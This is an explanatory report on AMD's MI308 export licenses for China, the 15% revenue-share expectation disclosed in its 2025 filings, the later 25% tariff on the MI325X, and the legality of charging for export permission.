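# AMD's third-quarter 2025 filing on MI308 licenses for China and the 15% revenue-share arrangement

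## Export controls on the MI308 and the August 2025 arrangement

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chip designer, sells the Instinct line of graphics processing units (GPUs) for training and running AI models. AMD designed the Instinct MI308 for China, with performance low enough to stay under US export limits. In early November 2025, AMD filed its Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that US public companies must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, for the three months that ended on September 27. AMD disclosed that the US government had granted some licenses to ship the MI308 to China, but that it had recorded no such sales in the quarter. It also disclosed that officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, although no regulation required companies to pay it.

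AMD's third-quarter 2025 securities filing includes an unusual disclosure: officials expect a 15% revenue-share payment that no rule requires. The arrangement follows from the export controls of 2022 and 2023, which gave AMD a reason to make the MI308.

### Chips built to fit under the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the export licensing system for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An export license is the government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given customer or country. BIS can require a license for products that exceed set performance thresholds, or for sales to foreign companies on its Entity List. A license requirement falls short of a ban because BIS can still approve a sale, with or without conditions.

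In October 2022 BIS imposed license requirements on the chips most useful for AI. Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, responded by redesigning two of them for China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia slowed the data connection between chips (from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second for the A100) and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

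BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by judging chips on total processing performance and performance density, roughly the processing power per unit area of silicon, so a slower connection no longer kept a chip under the limit. In November 2023, Nvidia announced a further downgraded chip, the H20, a version of its H100 with fewer processing cores but very fast memory, which suits it to inference, the work of running a model after training. AMD took the same approach with the MI308. According to the Congressional Research Service, both companies set their products for China just below the thresholds while keeping them useful for AI development.

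*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists three aims of the 2022 and 2023 controls. One was to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced chips to China. The H20 and the MI308 were in this category, so the controls deliberately left room for them, though some critics of the controls see them as evasion.

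### The April 2025 license requirement

That understanding lasted about a year and a half, until the government told both companies in April 2025 that they needed licenses for these products too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson who described the new requirement as covering the "Nvidia H20, AMD MI308, and their equivalents". Commerce was now naming specific products, so designing a chip to meet a published threshold did not protect it from a license requirement.

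AMD told investors about the requirement the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a short report that companies file when something important happens between quarters. AMD wrote that the requirement applied to exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in group D:5 in US regulations, which are under American arms embargoes. It also applied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries, wherever they took delivery. AMD expected to apply for licenses but had no assurance of getting them.

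AMD gave no reason for the change in its notice. Nvidia did in its own, reporting that officials had told it the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. Several members of Congress had already asked for restrictions on the H20, arguing that China could use it to build up its AI capabilities.

### What the requirement cost AMD

AMD made the MI308 for China, and the chip was hard to sell anywhere else. The company no longer expected to recover all the money it had tied up in MI308 stock and in commitments to buy more from its suppliers. Accounting rules require a company to record such a loss at once, as an inventory charge. In April, AMD warned of a charge of up to about $800 million (Nvidia, with far more at stake, warned of up to $5.5 billion). AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the second quarter, which ended on June 28, reported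 a charge of approximately $800 million under cost of sales.

The effect of the $800 million charge is clearest in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. AMD (2025) reported second-quarter revenue of $7,685 million and adjusted gross profit of $3,326 million, or 43% of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes stock-based pay and certain costs of past acquisitions. Without the charge, adjusted gross profit would have been $4,126 million, or about 54% of revenue. The adjusted margin was also 54% in the first quarter, so the charge explains essentially the whole fall. Under standard accounting rules, the second-quarter margin was 40%.

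AMD (2025) had forecast both the 43% and the 54% when it reported its first-quarter results, so neither surprised investors. The charge was still large for one product in one market. AMD's data center business had an operating loss of $155 million, compared with a profit of $743 million a year earlier, mainly because of the charge and partly because of higher research spending. The company as a whole had an operating loss of $134 million but reported net income of $872 million, largely because of an unrelated tax benefit.

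The $800 million covers inventory and purchase commitments, not lost sales, which are harder to estimate. AMD warned that it might not recover the charges if the government refused the licenses, which leaves open that it might recover some of the money if the government granted them.

### From assurances to a price

The reversal became public on July 14, when Nvidia announced that officials had told it they would approve licenses for the H20, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025). AMD said the next day that it also planned to restart shipments, but the assurance it had received seems weaker. Bloomberg's *AMD Says It Will Restart MI308 Sales to China After US Review* (2025) reports that, according to an AMD spokesman, the Commerce Department had told the company its MI308 applications would move forward for review. AMD left the MI308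 out of its third-quarter forecast because the applications were still under review on August 5.

At this stage nobody had publicly mentioned a payment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July that the renewed chip sales were linked to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China had been withholding. BIS lifted a similar license requirement on chip-design software that month, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports.

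The 15% arrangement became public on Sunday, August 10. Transport Topics' *Nvidia, AMD Agree to 15% Chip Revenue Share With US* relayed a Financial Times report citing a US official, who said Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China and AMD would give the same share of its MI308 revenue. Kitco's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue to US* (2025), a wire story, added that the Commerce Department had begun issuing licenses for the H20.

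President Trump confirmed the arrangement at a press conference the next day. He said he had first wanted 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down to 15%. He called the H20 "obsolete" and "essentially old", according to the Associated Press account in Fortune, *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). He also recalled telling Nvidia to pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters*.

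This story was about Nvidia, and the evidence for AMD comes from officials' statements. White House officials confirmed to reporters that the deal also applied to AMD, and one of them confirmed this to ABC News (Zahn, 2025, *What to know about the Trump administration's deal with AI chipmakers*). AMD did not answer requests for comment. In September the Congressional Research Service wrote that BIS had approved both chips in August on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Its footnotes for that sentence trace back to press reports from July and August, so it adds little independent confirmation.

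### The terms, as far as anyone outside knew them

As publicly outlined, the arrangement would give Nvidia and AMD export licenses and give the government 15% of the revenue from H20 and MI308 sales to China. Some reports described the 15% as applying to chip sales to China in general. Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent: Nvidia, AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test for Future Export Deals* (2025) described the payment as a share of profits, but the officials who confirmed the deal spoke of revenue. On $100 million of MI308 sales, 15% of revenue is $15 million whatever the chips cost to make, while 15% of profit would be much less.

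Nvidia said it would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20 chips in its quarter ending in late April if the government had not intervened. Under the August terms, it would have owed about $1.1 billion of those sales.

The government published no contract or regulation, and it did not say how or when the companies were to pay or what would happen to a license if a company declined. On August 12, the day after the president's announcement, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt told reporters that "the legality of it, the mechanics of it, is still being ironed out" at the Commerce Department, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House: Trump's Export Deals With Nvidia, AMD Could Expand to Other Firms* (2025). No one said more about the use of the money than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who suggested in Bloomberg's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China*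 (2025) that it could go toward paying down the national debt.

By mid-August 2025, the president had said the government would take a 15% share of the revenue, but the legal work had not yet been done. Critics were already pointing out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### The argument over the deal

The August 2025 arrangement combined the decision to allow MI308 exports to China with the decision to charge AMD 15% of the revenue. The arguments for the two decisions differ.

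The administration had a serious case for allowing the chip sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had argued in July that strict controls hand customers to Huawei, the Chinese technology company that makes its own AI chips. The National (2025) quoted him as saying, "We don't want to create demand for Huawei." On this view, if Chinese developers build on American hardware, China feels less pressure to perfect its own, and American technology becomes the standard. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis pointed to telecoms, where Western companies once led but Huawei later built much of the world's network. Bessent added that little was at risk, since the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack" from Nvidia's best.

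Liza Tobin, China director on the National Security Council under Trump and then Biden, disputed the last point. "They're still really good chips," she said, and the strong Chinese demand that Nvidia reported for the H20 gives her view some support, although Beijing was by then discouraging companies from buying it. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, doubted that sales would slow China's own efforts, because its government wants self-sufficiency and will keep funding it regardless of which chips China can buy in the meantime. If Miller is right, the strategic case for selling is much weaker, though the American companies would still earn the revenue.

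The charge is harder to defend on security grounds. Officials had told Nvidia in April that the license requirement addressed the risk of a chip ending up in a supercomputer, and paying the US government does not reduce that risk. If the risk was slight, it is hard to see why the chips needed a license. Bessent argued that the taxpayer gets a share of a sale the government has made possible. That is a reason to collect the money, but it has no bearing on whether a given shipment is safe.

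In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, warned that the arrangement gives agencies a budgetary reason to approve licenses that damage national security. This concern would be modest if the arrangement stopped at two chips, but Bessent wanted to expand it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025) reported that on August 13 he called the arrangement unique for now, but saw no reason to hold back with "the model and the beta test" in hand. He could see it spreading to other industries over time.

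Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, imagined executives in many industries working out whether the government could do the same to them. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which had both criticized Trump's tariffs on imports, issued no statements on the day he confirmed the charge on exports.

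## What the filing disclosed and why the forecast left out China

AMD described the licenses and the 15% arrangement in a few sentences of its Form 10-Q, which its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, signed on November 4, 2025. The overview of recent developments, in management's discussion of the results, mentions the licenses but not the 15% arrangement. A risk factor 23 pages later, a passage warning investors of something that could harm the company, covers both.

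### Licenses without sales

In the overview, AMD wrote that it had applied for and received "some licenses" to ship the MI308 to "certain China-based customers" but had recorded no MI308 revenue from such customers during the quarter. It said future sales would depend on customer demand, China's import control rules and its ability to obtain licenses.

AMD did not date the licenses. Its applications were still under review on August 5, so the government must have granted them in the following three months. The statement that AMD recorded no revenue covers only the quarter, which ended on September 27, so readers could not tell from the filing whether AMD sold any MI308 chips to China in October. AMD probably shipped none there during the quarter, because its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts on November 4 that the quarter's data center results were "without any MI308 sales", although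 a company sometimes ships goods before it can count the sale.

The conditions on future sales matter more. AMD still listed its ability to obtain licenses, which implies that the ones it had did not cover all the business it wanted. The other two conditions, customer demand and China's permission to import the chip, were outside Washington's control.

### The sentences on the 15%

In the risk factor, AMD repeated the news about the licenses and wrote that US officials "expressed an expectation" in August that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from licensed MI308 sales to China. AMD said the government had not, to date, published a regulation requiring this. It warned that any request for a percentage of its revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs, harm its competitive position and help competitors that are not subject to such arrangements.

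AMD wrote in the filing that officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue, but not that anyone had agreed to pay it. The president and White House officials, by contrast, had described a deal in August. AMD neither confirmed nor denied making one. The words "any request" also leave open whether the government had formally asked for the money.

AMD did not name the competitors in its warning. Nvidia faced the same 15%, so the warning probably refers to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which owe the US government no share of their sales in China. AMD also did not explain who might sue whom. Shareholders could object if the company paid money it did not legally owe, or AMD could end up in a dispute with the government.

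AMD has not explained its wording, so any account of its reasons is inference. The most obvious reason is that the wording was accurate, since officials had publicly stated the expectation and no regulation existed. It was also the safest wording available. If AMD had written that it had agreed to pay, it would have committed itself to a charge that critics were already calling unconstitutional. Calling the charge unlawful could have antagonized the government while AMD still needed more licenses from it. Not mentioning the charge was also risky, because investors could later complain that AMD had hidden a known cost.

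In its quarterly report of late August 2025, Nvidia had already described the H20 in almost identical terms, with the same "expectation" of 15%, the same lack of a regulation and the same warning about litigation, costs and competitors. AMD's lawyers may have adopted Nvidia's language, which makes AMD's phrasing weaker evidence about its own dealings with the government than it first appears.

### What AMD left out

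AMD did not disclose how many licenses it had received, which customers they covered, how many chips it could ship or when the licenses would expire. It also did not disclose whether the licenses themselves mention a payment.

That last omission matters most because an agency can attach conditions to an individual license without publishing a general regulation. AMD's statement that no regulation existed would therefore be true whether or not its licenses required it to pay 15%. Without that requirement, AMD could ship and wait for the government to ask for payment, but with it, AMD might breach its license by not paying.

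Other parts of the risk factor do not settle the matter. AMD's warning that licenses "may be temporary or could impose onerous conditions" does not necessarily refer to the 15%. It concerns licenses in general, and AMD had already warned of "burdensome conditions" in its previous 10-Q, before anyone had publicly mentioned a payment.

AMD's third-quarter accounts don't show whether it had agreed to pay the 15% share. The company had no MI308 revenue from China in the quarter, so even a firm agreement would have added nothing to its costs.

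### What changed between August and November

AMD filed its second-quarter 10-Q in early August, just before the arrangement became public. In the filing's export-control passage, AMD (2025) warned that it had no assurance the US government would grant it MI308 licenses "in a timely fashion or at all".

By November AMD had replaced this warning with a statement that it had some licenses. It had also added the sentences on the 15% and listed China's import control rules among the conditions for sales. In another new sentence, AMD warned that export controls were encouraging customers in China to look for alternatives to American chips. AMD had long listed Chinese competition as a risk, but it now identified Chinese import rules and buyers as specific obstacles to selling the MI308.

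AMD reported an MI308 inventory charge of about $800 million for the first nine months of 2025. The licenses had not yet led it to reverse any noticeable part of that charge.

### A forecast with no MI308 revenue

A 10-Q mainly reports what has already happened. AMD publishes its forecast, or guidance, in a separate earnings release, which came out on the day Hu signed the 10-Q. AMD (2025) forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $9.6 billion, plus or minus $300 million. That was about 25% more than a year earlier and 4% more than in the third quarter. The forecast included no revenue from MI308 shipments to China.

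In August, AMD forecast third-quarter revenue of about $8.7 billion and said it had left out the MI308 because its license applications were pending. In the November release, it gave no reason for leaving the chip out. The August explanation no longer applied because the government had since approved some of the applications.

The amount of money at stake is uncertain, but a question on the August earnings call gives a rough idea. According to AllMind's *AMD Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Thomas O'Malley, an analyst at the bank Barclays, asked how MI308 sales might compare with the figures AMD had given in the spring, $700 million for the second quarter and $800 million for the second half of the year. In her answer, Su neither disputed those figures nor offered new ones. Spread evenly over two quarters, $800 million is $400 million a quarter, or about 4% of AMD's fourth-quarter revenue forecast.

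MI308 sales of $400 million to China would be a small share of AMD's business, but they would exceed the forecast's margin of $300 million either way. If AMD had included them and forecast $10 billion with the same margin, losing those sales would have left revenue at $9.6 billion even if the rest of the business had performed exactly as expected. That is $100 million below the bottom of the range. Because AMD left the MI308 out, any sales to China would come on top of the forecast.

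Strong sales of other products also made it easier for AMD to be cautious. Its third-quarter revenue was $9.2 billion, above the top of the range it had forecast in August, with no revenue from the MI308. AMD credited its server processors and newer MI350 GPUs for a 22% rise in data center revenue from a year earlier, to $4.3 billion.

In August, Nvidia also left the H20 out of its forecast for the quarter ending in October. But its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips that quarter if geopolitical problems eased. AMD gave no such range for the MI308.

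### What Su told analysts

The only explanation from AMD's management came near the end of the November 4 earnings call. Joe Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked whether AMD was ready to ship the MI308 if it could, and how much difference the chip might make. According to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), Su replied that AMD had left the chip out of its fourth-quarter forecast because it was "still a pretty dynamic situation". She confirmed that AMD had received some licenses and thanked the administration for supporting them. She said AMD was still working with customers on "the demand environment" and the size of the opportunity, and would be able to say more in the next couple of months.

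Moore then asked whether AMD had chips to sell or would have to rebuild its stock. Su replied that AMD had some "work in process", meaning chips partway through manufacturing, but would "have to see" how demand developed. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which labels each speaker, gives the exchange in nearly the same words.

The word "dynamic" could refer to almost anything, but Su brought up demand in both answers and did not mention the 15% or the Chinese government in either. Moore did not get a figure for how much the MI308 might add.

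### Which reason fits best

Some of AMD's caution is explained by its having licenses for only certain customers and not knowing when others would follow. It told investors in both 10-Qs that unpredictable licensing makes shipments harder to forecast. That is a reason to forecast low MI308 sales to China, but AMD included none. If a licensed customer had placed a firm order for delivery by December, AMD could have counted that order and left out the rest.

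Unfinished stock is a better explanation for the third quarter than for the fourth. Su said on the August call that most of the MI308 inventory was work in process and that AMD would need "a couple of quarters" to run through it. Even with licenses in hand in August, AMD might have had few finished chips to sell by late September. By December it would have had several more months, presumably enough to finish some chips if it had buyers for them. Su's November answer suggests that AMD was waiting to see the demand. If so, the unfinished stock was partly a result of weak demand.

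The unsettled 15% payment is the weakest of the possible reasons for leaving China out of the forecast. On $400 million of sales, the government's share would be $60 million. That would reduce AMD's profit but leave most of the revenue, so AMD could have forecast the sales and warned about the cost. The payment could explain a forecast of zero only if AMD was refusing to ship until the legal position was clear, and nothing in Su's answers or the filing suggests that it was.

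The remaining factor was demand, which for American AI chips in China depended heavily on the government. On the August call, Su had already said new shipments were "subject to end customer demand and supply chain readiness", according to AlphaStreet's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc (AMD) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Beijing had begun to pressure buyers a few days earlier, on July 31, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. On August 12, the day after President Trump confirmed the 15% arrangement, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

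The pressure grew in the autumn. On September 17 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. On October 10 it reported that Chinese customs officers were checking chip shipments more strictly at major ports. These checks may be part of what AMD meant by "import control rules", a phrase it did not explain. On November 5, the day after Hu signed the 10-Q, Reuters reported that China had told new data center projects with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

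Most of these measures targeted Nvidia, and AMD never publicly linked any of them to its forecast. The November 5 report, on foreign AI chips in general, came too late to influence the forecast, although AMD may have known from its customers what was coming. But a Chinese company that had watched its government turn against the H20 had little reason to think the government would welcome the MI308.

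On November 19, Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended on October 26. Before the April license requirement, it had expected $7.1 billion for a single quarter. Kress said that large orders had never materialized, and she blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Nvidia sold almost nothing even though it had licenses and a much bigger Chinese business than AMD. AMD therefore had good reason not to count on any MI308 sales, whatever happened to its remaining license applications.

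## Sales, licenses and payment rules after the filing

On February 3, 2026, AMD (2026) reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China for the quarter that ended on December 27. Its November forecast had included none. This is close to the $400 million a quarter implied by the estimates that Barclays analyst O'Malley put to Su in August.

AMD's total revenue for the quarter was $10.27 billion, well above the $9.9 billion top of its forecast range. Without MI308 sales, it would have been $9.88 billion, just inside the range.

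Su told analysts on the February earnings call that the orders dated from early 2025. If so, customers placed them before the April license requirement and before Beijing began discouraging purchases of American chips. Some buyers still wanted the chips they had ordered, so demand was stronger than Su's cautious answers in November suggested. But the sales are poor evidence of how many new orders AMD could expect.

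### How the reversal worked

AMD's $800 million charge in the second quarter had reduced the book value of its MI308 inventory. Later sales of such inventory look unusually profitable because the company has already counted some or all of the cost. AMD's *Form 10-K/A*, which corrects part of its 2025 annual report, describes revenue from written-down inventory as having "a lower or no offsetting charge to cost of sales".

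Suppose a chip cost $100 to make and AMD wrote it down to zero in June. If AMD sold it for $110 in December, it would record $110 of revenue, no cost and a gross profit of $110. Across both quarters, AMD would have made only $10.

In the fourth quarter AMD reversed about $360 million of the original charge, which left a net charge of about $440 million for 2025. The reversal made the quarter look better than AMD's ordinary business had been, just as the charge had made the second quarter look worse. AMD therefore gave two versions of its adjusted gross margin:

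| Fourth quarter of 2025 | As reported | Without the reversal and MI308 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10,270 million | $9,880 million |
| Adjusted gross profit | $5,855 million | $5,425 million |
| Adjusted gross margin | 57% | 55% |

The $430 million difference in gross profit is more than the $390 million of revenue. A sale cannot add more to gross profit than its price, so roughly $40 million or more must have come from something other than the chips AMD sold that quarter. AMD did not break the amount down. The most likely source is the part of the original charge that covered commitments to buy from suppliers, because AMD may no longer have expected to lose money on some of them.

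### A forecast of $100 million and nothing beyond it

AMD forecast revenue of about $9.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. This time, the forecast included a figure for MI308 sales to China of about $100 million, or about 1% of the total.

Su told analysts that AMD was not forecasting further revenue from China because the situation was still very dynamic. She had given nearly the same explanation in November. AMD had applied for licenses for a more powerful chip, the MI325X, and was still working out what its Chinese customers wanted. The $100 million may have been the rest of the old orders, although AMD did not describe it that way.

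AMD's first-quarter revenue was $10.25 billion, again above the top of its forecast range. In discussing the results, AMD gave no figure for the MI308 and attributed the growth in data center revenue to its server processors and MI350 GPUs. Investors could not tell from that discussion whether the MI308 had brought in the expected $100 million.

The MI308 was also becoming less important to AMD as the rest of its business grew. Data center revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Another $390 million of MI308 sales would have been less than 5% of that.

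### Whether AMD paid the 15%

The government's 15% share of $390 million would be $58.5 million, or about 0.6% of AMD's fourth-quarter revenue and 3% of its operating income. That is small enough that AMD could have paid it without showing it separately in its accounts.

The best evidence that AMD intended to pay comes from Su. Reuters reported that she told a Wired magazine conference on December 4, 2025 that AMD had licenses for some MI308 shipments and was prepared to pay the 15% if it made them. This went further than the 10-Q, in which AMD had acknowledged only that officials expected the money. AMD later said the first shipments took place at the end of its fiscal year, within weeks of Su's statement. But her statement does not establish that the government ever collected anything.

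In its February 2026 annual report, AMD repeated its cautious November statement about the 15% almost word for word. The main change was that AMD also included the statement in the overview of the year's results, directly after the news that shipments had begun. AMD did not say there whether it had paid.

AMD repeated the passage in the risk factors of its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026 and used the same wording in its 10-Q for the quarter that ended on June 27, 2026. The arrangement was about a year old by then, but AMD still warned about "any request" for a share of its revenue.

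That wording is mild evidence against a payment. Companies take a legal risk if they describe an event as a possibility after it has happened, so AMD's lawyers would have had a reason to revise the sentence if the government had demanded the money. However, $58.5 million may have seemed too small to matter to investors, and companies often reuse risk factors from earlier reports with few changes.

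AMD's margin figures also don't show whether it paid the 15%. If AMD had counted the payment as a cost of sales, it would already be part of the $430 million difference in gross profit, which the release does not itemize. AMD could also have recorded the payment elsewhere in its accounts, or set money aside without paying it. Neither AMD's earnings release nor the passages on the 15% in these later filings report a payment, so the evidence shows at most that AMD was willing to make one.

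### From a revenue share to an import tariff

While the 15% arrangement was still not codified in a regulation, the administration created a different way to collect money on more powerful chips. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could ship its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25% of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). He said the same approach would apply to AMD.

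At first this resembled the August arrangement with a higher percentage. In January the administration used two measures to turn it into an import tariff.

The first was a proclamation of January 14, 2026, in which Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds. He exempted chips imported for many domestic uses, including American data centers, startups, research and public agencies. A company importing an H200 for a data center in Texas would not owe the tariff, but the exemptions do not cover chips on their way to China.

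On its own, the tariff would have raised little from sales to China, because manufacturers in Asia make these chips and a company could ship them to a Chinese customer without bringing them into the United States. The second measure, a BIS licensing rule published on January 15, prevented this. BIS had generally presumed that it would deny licenses for chips this powerful. It now agreed to consider applications case by case if the exporter met conditions that included independent testing in the United States, which meant the chips had to enter the country.

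According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), applicants also had to show that the exports would not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese buyers had compliance and screening procedures. Those conditions directly address supply and security. Testing can also serve security by confirming that a chip is no more powerful than its license allows. A laboratory in Taiwan could presumably confirm this too, but testing in the United States makes the tariff due.

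AMD reported in its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026 that the government had granted it some licenses in February to ship the MI325X to certain customers in China. The licenses require the chips to go through an inspection in the United States before AMD exports them to the customer, so AMD must pay the 25% tariff when it imports them.

The tariff on an imported shipment declared at $100 million is $25 million, compared with $15 million under the 15% arrangement on the same amount of revenue. The two charges are calculated on slightly different amounts, because the tariff applies to the value of the goods at the border, which may not equal what the final customer pays. More importantly, an importer knows when the tariff is due and which agency collects it, but nobody had published such terms for the 15% arrangement. It is a separate question whether the tariff is lawful, since in practice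 it charges for exports.

### Why the tariff does not reach the MI308

Trump's proclamation defines the covered chips by two measurements. One is total processing performance, the measure BIS adopted in 2023, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works with. The other is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can move data to and from its memory. A chip is covered if both measurements fall within either of these ranges:

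| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The ranges are so narrow that they effectively describe these two products. The MI308's performance is far below both ranges. Under the 2023 controls, any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a license for China. AMD designed the MI308 to avoid that requirement, so its total processing performance must be less than about a third of the first range's minimum.

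The tariff therefore did not replace the 15% arrangement for the MI308. AMD has described both since its first-quarter 10-Q, with the less certain 15% expectation applying to the weaker MI308, and US inspection and the 25% tariff applying to the MI325X.

### The license records of November 2026

Export license applications are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to export to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that the companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals run from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six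 Months* (2026).

AMD had a substantial share. EconoTimes lists these approvals by customer, which together account for about two thirds of the total:

| Customer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
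| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS limited how many chips each supplier could sell to one customer. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that Nvidia had applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone.

The committee's tables, dated May 11, mark these approvals "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had started but were "very few", according to Reuters reporting relayed by J News Network. The press accounts connect the records with the H200 and the MI325X and do not mention the MI308. AMD received its first MI308 licenses before the period the records cover and had shipped some of those chips by the end of December. The 300,000 AMD chips in the tables therefore do not show how many MI308s AMD sold.

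Chris McGuire, a former US official, calculated that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

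Harrell warned in August 2025 that a share of the revenue would give agencies a reason to grant harmful licenses. An administration interested only in the money would presumably have approved more than a quarter of the chips, but the money may still have influenced the approvals it did grant.

Some H200s reached customers after May. On November 17, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China, though it said it had since stopped shipping the H200 there. If the tariff had been charged on that full amount, the government would have collected about $600 million, roughly ten times the $58.5 million at issue for AMD. AMD said only that it complies with US export laws, not whether it has shipped any MI325X chips to China.

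### China's decisions on imports

China can still block a chip that the United States has licensed for export. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter the country. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. In November, Patrick Moorhead, a chip industry analyst, was still blaming limited sales on Beijing's reluctance to allow imports.

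AMD faced the same uncertainty over the MI325X. In its 10-Qs for the first and second quarters of 2026, it wrote that it did not yet know whether China would allow any imports of the chip. AMD would owe the 25% tariff when it brought the chips into the United States, before they reached China, so it could pay the tariff on chips that China then refused. For the MI308, AMD continued to list China's import control rules among the conditions for future sales.

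Chinese companies could also lease computing power from data centers in other countries, which let them use American chips without importing them. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule to restrict this. The rule could make imported chips more attractive to Chinese companies, if their government permits the imports.

AMD reported in its second-quarter 10-Q that China's State Council had issued two decrees in 2026 expanding the authorities' power to act against foreign companies that implement or assist other countries' export controls. AMD warned that it could face conflicting legal obligations. It must follow the conditions of its American licenses to ship at all, but China could now penalize it for enforcing American controls.

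## Whether the government may charge for permission to export

The 15% arrangement and the 25% chip tariff both require a company to pay the US government in order to sell AI chips to China. Two laws may forbid that. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind US export licensing, bars fees connected with license applications, and the Export Clause of the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The statute is the bigger obstacle for the 15% arrangement, while the Constitution is probably the bigger one for the tariff, because those chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

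### The ban on license fees

Under ECRA, the government may not charge companies a fee "in connection with" filing an export license application or with the work of handling and considering it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decision interpreting this ban as of March 23, 2026, and there appears to have been none by early December. Any prediction of how a court would rule therefore rests mostly on the statute's wording.

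The ban clearly covers a filing fee. The government could argue that it does not cover the 15%, because a company would owe that money on its sales, after BIS has finished considering the application. But President Trump described the payment as something he wanted in return for letting Nvidia sell. It is hard to see how a payment for a favorable decision could be unconnected with the consideration of the application.

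The government has not publicly named another law as authority for the 15% charge, and the obvious candidates offer weak support. The Independent Offices Appropriation Act lets agencies charge for services, but *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court has read it to allow only fees based on the cost of a specific service. Trump based many of his import tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, that this law does not authorize tariffs. It is therefore unlikely to authorize a charge on exports.

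The remaining argument is that the 15% is not a fee, because it does not pay for BIS's work. This might avoid ECRA's ban on fees, but only by making the payment look like a tax, and the power to tax belongs to Congress. Dong, a former advocacy-group litigator who wants someone to sue, considers the arrangement unlawful on this ground too.

### Whether the companies' consent matters

The administration's best remaining argument is that the companies agreed to pay. In August 2025 a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. Thea Kendler, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, still called the legal authority "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process".

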